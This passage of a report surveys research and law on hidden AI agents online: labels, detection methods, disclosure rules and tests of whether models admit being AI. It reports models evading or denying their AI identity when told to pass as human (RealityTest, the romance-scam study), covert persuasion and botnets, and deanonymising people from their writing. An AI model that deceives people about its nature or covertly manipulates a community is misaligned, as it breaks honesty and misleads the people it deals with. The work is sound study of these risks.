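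In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced people's belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody took it there. By contrast, the strength of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

If this is the reason, a label should weaken an invented life story, like those on ChangeMyView, more than it weakens a reasoned argument. Gallegos and colleagues used evidence-based messages. They expect labels to matter more if AI persuasion becomes more personal, but they did not test this.

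### Telling people what the agent is trying to do

A label can also state the agent's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. A third group saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its goal.

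| What participants saw | Average change in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence. People who saw them said they argued back more in their heads. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

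The AI label failed in this experiment partly because, even without it, at least 98% of people knew they had talked to a chatbot. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people learn that an apparent human is artificial.

It also can't show which part of the card mattered. People may have reacted mainly to the order to hide the goal, which makes any campaign look dishonest. A campaign that gave its chatbot no such order might lose less by publishing its instructions.

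Other evidence on disclosing aims is mixed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people warned about a model's political bias found it less persuasive. In the online shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the researchers warned shoppers that a chatbot would promote some products and marked those products as "Sponsored", but concluded that this was not enough to help people recognise the persuasion.

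Disclosing an agent's purpose also requires the operator to tell the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit. Operators might resist, since the campaign in the study lost half of its persuasive effect and some of its reputation.

### Why the experiments disagree

One possible explanation is that disclosure matters when players' interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can exploit you, so you might be more careful with a machine. In the colouring game, everyone wanted the same result, and in the ArgumentBot discussions nobody could win at another's expense.

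Two later experiments count against this. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated when they knew ChatGPT was deciding, compared with 56% when a human was. In a game where both players won by choosing the same option, disclosure also reduced the share picking the most popular option from 69% to 60%, even though neither player could gain by letting the other down.

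The design may have exaggerated these differences. Participants made separate decisions for a human partner and for ChatGPT, which invited them to treat the two differently.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, reported the opposite combination. The players' interests conflicted, but the label had no detectable effect. In each round of their game, three people and a bot each decided how many of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so each token a player put in returned only 0.375 to that player and gave the other three 1.125 between them.

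The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Contributions were 0.40 tokens lower in the groups told it was an AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 lower to 2.95 higher. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis did not account for members of the same group influencing one another.

Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had contributed. They behaved much the same whether it always gave everything or always gave nothing, so the label's small effect is unsurprising. The human majority may also have limited the label's effect. Mutzner and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines, and only rewards and punishments together closed the gap.

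A better explanation may be that disclosure matters when people have to guess what a particular partner will do. In the prisoner's dilemma and Dvorak's games, players choose before seeing the other's choice, so they rely on what they believe about machines. In the colouring game, players can see a bot's colour and respond to it. In the shared-pot game, they can't connect any action with the bot. This explanation fits all four experiments, but none was designed to test it. Repeating the shared-pot game with each player's contribution visible could test it directly.

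#### Trusting a speaker or judging an argument

People who read an argument can judge it for themselves, which may be why labels had little effect in Gallegos's study. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* partly supports this. Before people saw how good the advice was, they preferred the AI's in 27% of ethical dilemmas. That rose to 47% when they had seen its quality and knew its source, and to 53.7% when the researchers did not disclose the source. Seeing the quality of the advice changed preferences much more than hiding its source did.

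Experiments on conspiracy theories complicate this explanation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs held by 955 people. They described it to some as an AI and to others as an "expert". People became about 10 points less confident in the conspiracy theories and 5 points less confident in the other beliefs, and the description made no significant difference. But "expert" did not explicitly mean human, and 21% of the people who saw that description suspected an AI.

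In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. To hide the chatbot, they told some participants that they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and added delays and spelling mistakes. Confidence in the theories fell by about 13 points among people who thought they were talking to a human, but by only 7 among those who knew it was an AI.

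The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that the supposed human was real, so those who remained may have been unusually trusting. If those 87 had changed their minds as much as the people who knew about the AI, including them would have reduced the six-point gap to about four points. If they had not changed their minds at all, the gap would have been less than two points. Some people would also recognize a real hidden agent as an AI, so the smaller gaps may be more realistic.

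Ballot and colleagues' participants thought the AI was less neutral than the supposed human, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference. People can't easily check a claim about vaccine safety during a conversation, so they may have to trust the speaker even when offered evidence. But the researchers asked about neutrality afterwards, so participants might have called the AI biased because it had failed to convince them.

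In Tomaino's experiments on everyday questions, people changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Taken together, these studies do not support a general rule that hidden agents persuade better than disclosed ones.

#### Older and newer systems

The dates of the studies do not fit well with the idea that people have become used to AI since the early experiments. Shirado and Christakis ran their main experiments in 2015 and 2016, before Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran theirs in 2017 and 2018, yet only the later study found a significant negative effect of disclosure. The effect also appeared in Dvorak and colleagues' games with ChatGPT, and previous experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce it.

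Attitudes could also be getting worse. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences and bad publicity have made people more cautious about language models, especially on health. This might explain why their results differ from Boissin's, but the two studies also covered different topics and used different models. Researchers would need to repeat the same experiment over several years to find out.

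### Protection in a group and the right to know

These results leave open whether AI labels help readers discount synthetic consensus, because each person in the persuasion experiments read only one message or talked to one chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise apply their conclusion only to direct conversations with chatbots, not to social media feeds, where people may not know who produced a post.

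Labels can also create false confidence if only honest operators use them. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes earlier research in which labelling some false news stories made people more likely to believe the unlabelled false ones. Similarly, members who often see labelled AI accounts may assume that all the others are human.

Whether people are owed disclosure does not depend on what they would do with the information. The arguments from trust and from a group's right to set its own membership apply even if labelling an agent as artificial would change nobody's mind. The operator also has less reason to leave the label off if it makes no difference to the agent's work.

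A large drop in cooperation doesn't settle whether bots should disclose themselves either. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with the machines must decide whether better cooperation is worth being deceived. A bot can't ask their permission to hide without revealing itself, so people would have to agree on a policy in advance. The researchers compare hiding a bot to holding orchestra auditions behind a screen, which makes hiring fairer by preventing discrimination. They add that hiding a bot is harder to justify, because it may conflict with respect for the people it deceives.

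In some of Dvorak and colleagues' games, people knew that their partner might have secretly handed the decision to ChatGPT, but not whether this had happened. They behaved much as they did with partners they knew were human. This suggests a possible compromise, in which a group agrees to admit artificial members without learning which they are, and might still cooperate as well as before. But those players were strangers who played each game once for small sums. Members of a support forum who come back every day and tell one another about their illnesses might find the uncertainty much harder to accept.

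## How hidden agents can be detected

An operator who wants to deceive a group won't label their agents, so others have to find them. Members can use their judgement, software can classify texts or accounts, investigators can look for accounts that act together, and platforms can ask each account holder to prove that they are a person.

### Human judgement

People in a text chat have little evidence of who is an AI beyond what the others write and how quickly they reply. In a team experiment by Yan and colleagues, some teammates were AIs, and participants were asked afterwards whether they thought each teammate was human or AI, or were not sure. They flagged 30.8% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones.

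*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines why people were so bad at identifying AI teammates in what appears to be the same experiment. Participants were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly and less likely to suspect those who wrote conversationally. But in teams of two people and one AI, reply speed did not reliably distinguish AIs from people, and the AIs wrote more conversationally than the people. Participants who knew more about AI were no better at identifying it.

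A statistical model picked out the AI in 95% of these teams, using features of the chats such as word choice and tone. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time. The model's task was easier than a forum moderator's, though, because it had been trained on other chats with the same kind of agent, and each team contained exactly one AI.

Those participants had no warning that AIs might be present, and people who are looking for AIs may do better. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people joined four-member chat rooms with language models and were asked after three minutes to pick out the humans. They were 72% accurate overall, but half of the participants they picked as human were AIs. The AIs were fairly small models whose messages were more than three times as long as people's, so a more capable agent would probably have fooled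 more people.

Most other results are closer to chance. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in Finland tried to tell a language model from a person in 36 games. Their final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to expose the model. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people saw pairs of group discussions, one real and one simulated by language models, and picked the real one 61% of the time. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* cites human accuracy of 50% to 52% in detecting AI text in general.

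Practice can help when people know one another. Schumacher and colleagues found that students playing DoppelBot got better at spotting AI impostors, even as the impostors became more personalised. The students came to rely less on wording and more on what they knew about their classmates and surroundings. For example, a student could ask what happened at lunch, but strangers on a large forum don't have that kind of shared experience to ask about. Knowing someone well isn't always enough, though. Schumacher and colleagues cite an experiment in which close friends and relatives failed to identify an AI imitation 44% of the time.

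### How much a flag tells you

A flag is good evidence that a member is artificial only if agents are flagged much more often than humans. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 100 are artificial, and people there judge one another as accurately as participants did in the team experiment. They would flag about 31 of the agents and 248 of the 900 humans. Only 31 of the 279 flagged members, or 11%, would be artificial, compared with 10% of all members, so a flag would be almost no evidence that a member is artificial.

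Now suppose a classifier catches 90% of the 100 agents and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 humans. It would flag 90 agents and 45 humans. This is far more useful, but only 67% of the flags would be correct. If 10 of the 1,000 members were artificial, it would flag nine agents and about 50 humans, and only 15% of the flags would be correct.

A flag multiplies the odds that a member is artificial by a factor equal to the share of agents caught divided by the share of humans wrongly flagged. That factor is about 1.1 for the people in the experiment and 18 for the classifier. Catching every agent would raise the classifier's factor only to 20, while cutting its false positives from 5% to 1% would raise it to 90. When agents are rare, a classifier's users should therefore care more about how rarely it wrongly flags humans than about whether it catches the last few agents.

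### Classifiers of accounts

Researchers first tried to identify social bots one account at a time. Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, scored Twitter accounts by comparing their profiles, contacts, posting times and language with those of known bots and humans.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) is designed to detect accounts run by language models. It combines the text of posts with profile settings, such as language and time zone, and a record of the account's actions. Automated accounts often repeat the same sequences of actions, so software can compress their records more than a typical person's.

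Published accuracy figures for account classifiers can be misleading. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that many tests compare bots with randomly chosen users. If most of those users post much less than bots, a classifier can score well just by flagging busy accounts. A fairer test would compare bots with equally active humans. It would also include later events and other platforms, because classifiers often fail when bots adopt new characters. So there is no single reliable figure for how well classifiers work now, though Reddit's filters caught 21 of the 34 accounts used on ChangeMyView.

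### Classifiers of text

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, a network of 1,140 fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. The accounts posted stolen images and replied to one another. According to the paper, their coordination revealed that they were fake, but the best text classifiers of the time could not tell them from human accounts.

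Text classifiers have improved greatly since then. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested language models and specialised detectors on more than 36,000 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one, about 0.01%.

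The table shows how much such a low false positive rate would matter if a classifier did equally well at identifying group members.

| Who or what flags members | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 1 member in 10 is artificial | If 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment by Yan and colleagues | 30.8% | 27.6% | 11% | 1% |
| Imaginary classifier | 90% | 5% | 67% | 15% |
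| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

The last row is probably too optimistic. One mistake in 9,687 texts is too few to measure the error rate precisely. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Nobody can be sure who wrote those articles, but if all those flags were mistakes and the same rate applied to a forum, the 99% in the table would fall to about 66%.

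#### Short messages

The documents in Desai's tests averaged 751 words, far more than a typical chat message. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read two dialogues and tried to choose the one with no AI speaker. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models in the test, was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models would probably do better. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of influence operations on the messaging service Telegram, adds that text detectors have limited reliability on short social media posts in several languages.

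One test that included Reddit posts had more encouraging results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. This rules out a very high error rate, but a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts would still have a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them.

#### Texts that people and AI write together

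Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge separately who had supplied a text's ideas and who had written its words. When the ideas came from a person and an AI had written or polished the text, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's wording 81% of the time and the human origin of the ideas 99% of the time. The AI had edited some of these texts only very lightly. Judging ideas and wording separately could help a forum distinguish someone who has a model tidy her notes from an operator whose agent decides what to argue.

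The opposite case, in which people have retold an AI's ideas in their own words, is harder for most models. Leading models identified the source of the ideas between 30% and 98% of the time.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on how its users treat uncertain verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled a human-written essay "AI". But when the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as evidence of AI use, its false positive rate rose about tenfold.

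#### Tracing the model behind a text

A text can sometimes show which company's model wrote it, so an investigator could learn which vendor to ask about an anonymous agent. In Desai's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For models from eight other developers, it was right only 20% of the time, and it attributed nearly all texts from the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Anthropic. A confident answer could therefore send the investigator to the wrong company.

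### Detecting coordination among accounts

Even if an operator's accounts each look ordinary, several may share the same posts or links more often than unconnected people would. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to look for accounts that work together.

In one detection method, researchers first list the posts each account shared, the hashtags it used and the websites it linked to. For each kind of activity, they then build a network in which every link between two accounts has a similarity score. The score is 0 if the accounts have nothing in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

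Rare items count for more. An item's weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag used by 10 has a weight of 4.6, while one used by 500 has a weight of 1.1.

#### Comparing the network with chance

Two very active accounts will share many popular hashtags even if their owners don't know each other. The researchers therefore simulate pairs of accounts that are as active as the real ones but pick items at random, favoring popular ones. If 50 of 100,000 simulated pairs are at least as similar as the real pair, the p-value is about 0.0005, so chance is a poor explanation for the similarity.

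In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. An investigator who looked only at similarity would have treated both pairs as equally suspicious.

Silva and colleagues then multiply a pair's p-values for posts, hashtags and links, so three values of 0.1 become 0.001. For each account, they multiply these results across all the accounts that share something with it, and they rank the accounts with the lowest products first. The products are useful for deciding which accounts to examine first, but they are not true probabilities, because people who care about a subject tend to share both its hashtags and its links.

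#### Inspecting the clusters

Someone then has to find out what the connected accounts are doing. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) began with 49,333 accounts that had some similarity to another account. The researchers kept the strongest 0.001% of the links and dropped clusters of fewer than six accounts. This left 11 clusters containing 542 accounts, few enough for them to examine each cluster by hand and see what it was promoting.

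Human inspection matters because a cluster may be innocent, such as union members sharing a strike announcement. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that LLM agents can produce campaign-like patterns without direct human control, so even a cluster of artificial accounts doesn't prove that somebody ordered them to work together.

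#### How well coordination detection works

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that a platform had already identified. Given a randomly chosen account from an operation and a randomly chosen ordinary account, the best version ranked the operation's account as more suspicious about 75% of the time on average. It was almost perfect for one Venezuelan operation but scored only 34% for one Iranian operation, which is worse than guessing. Only about half of the operations' 9,822 accounts had enough activity for the method to compare.

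A dense cluster of accounts is, by itself, weak evidence of an operation. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied 26 known operations and found unusually dense clusters almost everywhere they looked, including clusters that were not the operation. When they combined seven kinds of activity, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the cluster they found belonged to the operation, depending on how they modelled chance.

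Choosing a model of chance is difficult because people often react to the same news at the same time. Treating none of this overlap as chance will make ordinary users look coordinated, while treating all of it as chance may hide a real campaign. The theory predicted that detection would be easy for 84% of the combinations of operation and activity under the simplest model of chance, but for only 36% under a model that allowed for posts going viral.

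The size of the group also matters. One practical test can detect a coordinated group only if the strength of its coordination exceeds √n / (k − 1), where n is the total number of accounts and k is the number working together. Strength measures how far the coordination in the group's timing exceeds what chance would produce. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs a strength above 1, while a group of 11 needs a strength above 10. The average strength in the real operations was between about 0.4 and 3.4, depending on the model of chance. The test is therefore better suited to finding large campaigns than a few accounts in one thread.

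Results from known operations may also be too optimistic, because platforms had already caught those operations. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to be harder to find, and think detection should aim to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be discovered, because it can't stop all of them. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) also notes that investigators often identify campaigns only after people have read the posts.

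### False accusations and imagined bots

On a forum with 100,000 human members, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of humans as artificial agents would flag 5,000 people. At an error rate of 0.01%, it would still flag 10. A wrongly flagged member might lose her account, or keep it but no longer be believed by other members.

Some people's writing may be mistaken for AI text more often than others'. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails and thought being autistic had contributed to the mistake. An autistic student who faced a similar accusation thought her "formulaic" writing might resemble AI text. Two researchers tested detectors on their own writing, found far more false positives than the makers had reported, and suggested that their neurodivergence might be a factor. These individual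 cases and the small collection of texts don't show how much higher the error rate is for autistic writers, but they are a good reason to measure it before using a detector to punish anyone.

People can also wrongly accuse others of being bots without using detection software. In *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none", 2026), the Ukrainian outlet Texty describes a 2023 study from Indiana University. Participants overestimated both how common bots were and how well they could recognise them. They also thought other people were more vulnerable to bots than they were.

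People who overestimate how common bots are will find weak suspicions too convincing. Suppose someone believes that half of a forum's members are artificial when the true share is 10%. If a member is flagged, and the flag is as unreliable as those in the team experiment, this person would put the chance that the member is artificial at 53%. The correct figure is 11%.

Calling an opponent a bot is also an easy way to avoid answering them. Texty discusses an unconfirmed story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said the story supported a comforting belief that one's political opponents are not real. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome the discovery of their own agents because it makes everyone more suspicious.

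### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Instead of looking for agents, a platform could ask members to prove that they are people, as the 2024 proposal *Personhood credentials* suggests.

An issuer, such as a government office, would check that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials. It might examine a passport, meet the applicant or scan her iris. Her phone would then store the credential. When a forum asked for proof, the phone would show mathematically that she held a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum would also receive a code that was the same each time she visited but different on every other site. It could use the code to refuse her a second account, but not to track her on other sites.

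Credentials would make fake crowds harder to create. An operator who wanted six verified accounts on a forum that accepted one issuer would need credentials from six people. But if the forum accepted five issuers, one person might be able to open five accounts.

A credential has no accuracy rate comparable to a classifier's. Its reliability would depend as much on how issuers and holders behave as on cryptography. Forging the mathematical proof should be practically impossible, so most failures would come from issuers that gave someone two credentials, or from people who lost, lent or sold theirs.

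#### The privacy costs

The forum would not learn a member's name, but the issuer might need her documents or a scan of her body, which somebody could steal or misuse. A dissident may not trust her government to issue a credential, and a refugee may lack the papers to get one. If many sites required credentials, issuers would have great power over who could speak online. Because the code is permanent, someone whom a forum banned at 17 could still be unable to join at 40.

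A credential can't keep people anonymous if they can be identified from their writing. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind a Reddit comment from its text alone 31% of the time, and 69% of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It also named the reviewers behind 55% of about 15,000 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The same kind of software that can detect a hidden agent can therefore also identify the anonymous people talking to it.

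#### Verified people can still post AI text

A credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that she wrote what her account posts. A verified member could paste in comments from a language model or let an agent run her account. All 5,000 supporters in the tax campaign that Kunst and colleagues imagine could pass a credential check.

A forum that wanted to exclude AI writing would therefore still have to examine the text. If a classifier wrongly flagged a verified member's comments as AI-written, her credential could prove that she was a person, but not that she had written them herself.

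## Disclosure rules for AI agents, and how agents behave under them

Nobody can find every hidden agent, so governments, platforms and AI developers also rely on rules that require agents or their operators to identify themselves. Such a rule needs more detail than "say that it is an AI".

A disclosure rule has to specify whether people should learn only that a participant is artificial, or also who operates it and what the operator wants. The matplotlib agent was open about being an AI, but nobody could tell who operated it. The rule also has to specify who should be told. An agent could tell the person it is replying to, every member of the group, or only the moderators, but none of these disclosures would necessarily reach someone who finds the discussion through a search engine a year later.

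An agent could identify itself as an AI when it joins, in every message, or only when someone asks. In a customer service chat, one notice at the start is enough, because the only other person is there to see it. In a forum, many readers arrive later and may see only a single comment, so they could miss that notice. Most disclosure rules also make exceptions, such as for police work.

### What existing rules require

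California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies only if the person using a bot intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, and is trying to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*). An operator who hides a bot but has it say only true things could therefore argue that the law doesn't apply. Operators can also avoid liability by posting a clear and conspicuous notice that the account is a bot, and the notice doesn't have to name the operator.

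California's bot law covers an account only if all or substantially all of its posts or actions are "not the result of a person", according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). An account whose owner approves every post might not count as a bot.

The European Union's AI Act covers much more. Most of the transparency duties in its Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The EU had just postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, but it left Article 50 largely unchanged, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* notes. Companies whose systems were already on the market got an extension to start marking AI-generated content, which ended on 2 December 2026, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

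Three of the duties in Article 50 matter for hidden agents:

- A company that provides an AI system for interacting directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, no later than the first interaction. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.
- A company that provides a system for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
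- Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text informing the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Newer American state laws mostly concern businesses and their customers. Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose this without being asked in high-risk conversations, such as those about health. Maine's 2025 law bans using a chatbot in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless the business clearly says it is not. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice whenever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows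 a user is a minor, the chatbot must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

Reddit, where the ChangeMyView experiment took place, announced its own rules on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, 2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an "App" label. Reddit had previously labelled only the content these apps posted, but began labelling their profiles on 31 March (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). Developers register their automated accounts to receive the label.

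Reddit's label applies to automated accounts, not to AI-written text. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that Reddit's policies allow people to use AI to write posts and comments, though moderators can set stricter rules for their own communities.

| Rule | What people learn | Who learns it | When | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
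| California bot law | The account is a bot | People it communicates with | No set time | Only deception aimed at a sale or an election |
| EU Article 50, interactive systems | They are dealing with AI | People who interact with it | By the first interaction | Not if obvious; some police work |
| Utah | They are dealing with AI | Consumers | When they clearly ask, or at the start for some professions | Consumer dealings and licensed services |
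| Maine | They are not dealing with a human | Consumers | No set time | Only if a reasonable consumer could be misled |
| California companion law | The chatbot is not human | Its users | No set time for adults; every three hours for minors | Only companion chatbots |
| Reddit | The account is automated | Anyone who sees the label | All the time | Not AI text that a person posts |

No rule in the table requires operators to tell members who they are or what they want. Reddit may know which developer registered an account, but users learn only that software runs it. These rules therefore partly address the argument from trust but do little about hidden purposes. This gap matters because in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot lost influence when people saw its instructions but not when they saw only an AI label.

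### Never denying it and announcing it unasked

AI developers also set rules for their own models. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The word "sincerely" allows role-play, because a user who asks Claude to play a detective and then asks the detective whether he is human already knows he is an AI. Claude should also avoid actively deceiving anyone it deals with, which would rule out joining a town's online forum and claiming to have grown up there.

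This duty is weaker than the one in Article 50, which requires an agent's provider to make sure people find out they are dealing with an AI without having to ask. An agent that never denies being an AI could post under a plain username for months without anybody finding out, as long as nobody asked. Claude's rule, like the answer-when-asked duty that Gausen and colleagues propose, does little for people who only read an agent's posts.

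In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and transparency, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Faithfulness to human intent conflicts with honesty and transparency when an operator wants an agent to pass as human. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also prohibited customers from impersonation and deceit, and banned political campaigning and lobbying altogether. The ban on campaigning and lobbying depends on the operator's purpose, so even an agent labelled as AI can break it.

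### A neighbour's agent and a building plan

Suppose Priya lives on Mill Road, next to a site where a developer wants to build flats. She tells an LLM agent to follow the neighbourhood forum and argue against the plan from an account called "Mill Road resident". The agent writes and posts without checking with her. The town council will decide on the plan in two months.

If the forum were in California, the bot law would probably not require Priya to disclose anything, because a council's decision is not an election. If the plan went to a local referendum, the law could apply, but only if she also meant to deceive her neighbours about the content of the posts. It might cover an agent that made up a flood risk, but probably not one that argued honestly about parking while hiding what it was. The Utah, Maine and companion chatbot laws would not require disclosure either, because nobody is selling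 her neighbours anything or offering them companionship.

In the EU, the main duty would fall on the company that supplied the agent, which would have to design it so that neighbours who exchanged messages with it learned that it was an AI. Priya would probably have no duty to label the posts, because the Act's rules for users of AI do not cover purely personal activity. A public relations firm that the developer hired to argue for the flats would have to label its posts, because it would be using AI professionally to write about a matter of public interest. The firm could avoid this duty if an employee reviewed each post and the firm took editorial responsibility, but the supplier's duty would still apply.

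If the forum were on Reddit, the account would need the "App" label because software runs it. Priya could paste the same comments into her own account without a label, unless the moderators had banned AI text. This distinction makes sense if the concern is one person running hundreds of accounts, but it makes less sense to a neighbour who wants to know whether anyone on Mill Road thought about the drains.

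Which developer's rules apply depends on the model Priya uses. An agent built on Claude could argue her case, but it could not claim to be human if a neighbour asked whether a real person was behind the comments. It could truthfully say that it was an AI posting for a resident. The account name, "Mill Road resident", is harder to judge, because it describes Priya rather than the agent, and most readers would assume that it described whoever was writing. OpenAI's 2025 ban on lobbying might prevent an agent built on its models from writing to councillors, but it is less clear whether the ban would cover arguing with neighbours on a forum.

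A better account name would be "AI agent for a Mill Road resident who opposes the flats". Readers would know what was posting, roughly whom it represented and what she wanted, and Priya could stay anonymous. None of the rules described here would require all of that. Such a requirement would also face a strong form of the free-speech objection to labels, because Priya chose the message and it is political.

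### Do models admit to being AI?

A duty to answer truthfully protects people only if they ask whether they are talking to an AI and the model says it is one. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, examined both conditions. In its survey of 503 people in Britain, 63% had ever been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was a bot. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life, with questions such as "Are you married?", and 11% set a test, such as a request for a video call. More than a third did not really probe, although some people had misunderstood the instructions. People were less direct in dating conversations, probably because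 the question could offend a real match. The same awkwardness could easily arise on a neighbourhood forum, where the question would insult a real person.

The researchers gave 17 text models and 6 speech models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and asked them the participants' direct questions. The role instructions did not mention disclosure. Individual text models clearly stated that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, at 92%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time, but its older GPT-4o only 13%.

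For text, the wording of the question explained 26% of the variation in disclosure, while the choice of model explained 18%. A person who phrases the question unusually may therefore get a different answer from the same model. The researchers counted evasive replies as failures to disclose, along with outright claims to be human, so GPT-4o's 13% disclosure rate does not mean that it lied 87% of the time.

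The researchers then tested how easily an operator could change the answers of the three best text models and the three best speech models:

| Instructions to the model | Share of direct questions answered with a clear disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 75% to 91% |
| A role | 52% to 78% |
| A role and "Never say you are AI" | 3% to 27% |

Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from almost 90% without instructions to below 5% with the last instruction. This conflicts with Anthropic's constitution, though perhaps less than it appears to, because a model can change the subject without denying that it is an AI. Still, a person who asks directly and gets an evasive answer doesn't learn whether she is talking to an AI.

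*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found an even starker result: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 never admitted to being an AI in 300 attempts. The researchers instructed each model to play a human, then put five questions or demands to it, 20 times apiece. Some simply asked "Are you a bot?", while another told the model that deceiving people with AI was unethical and that it should confess.

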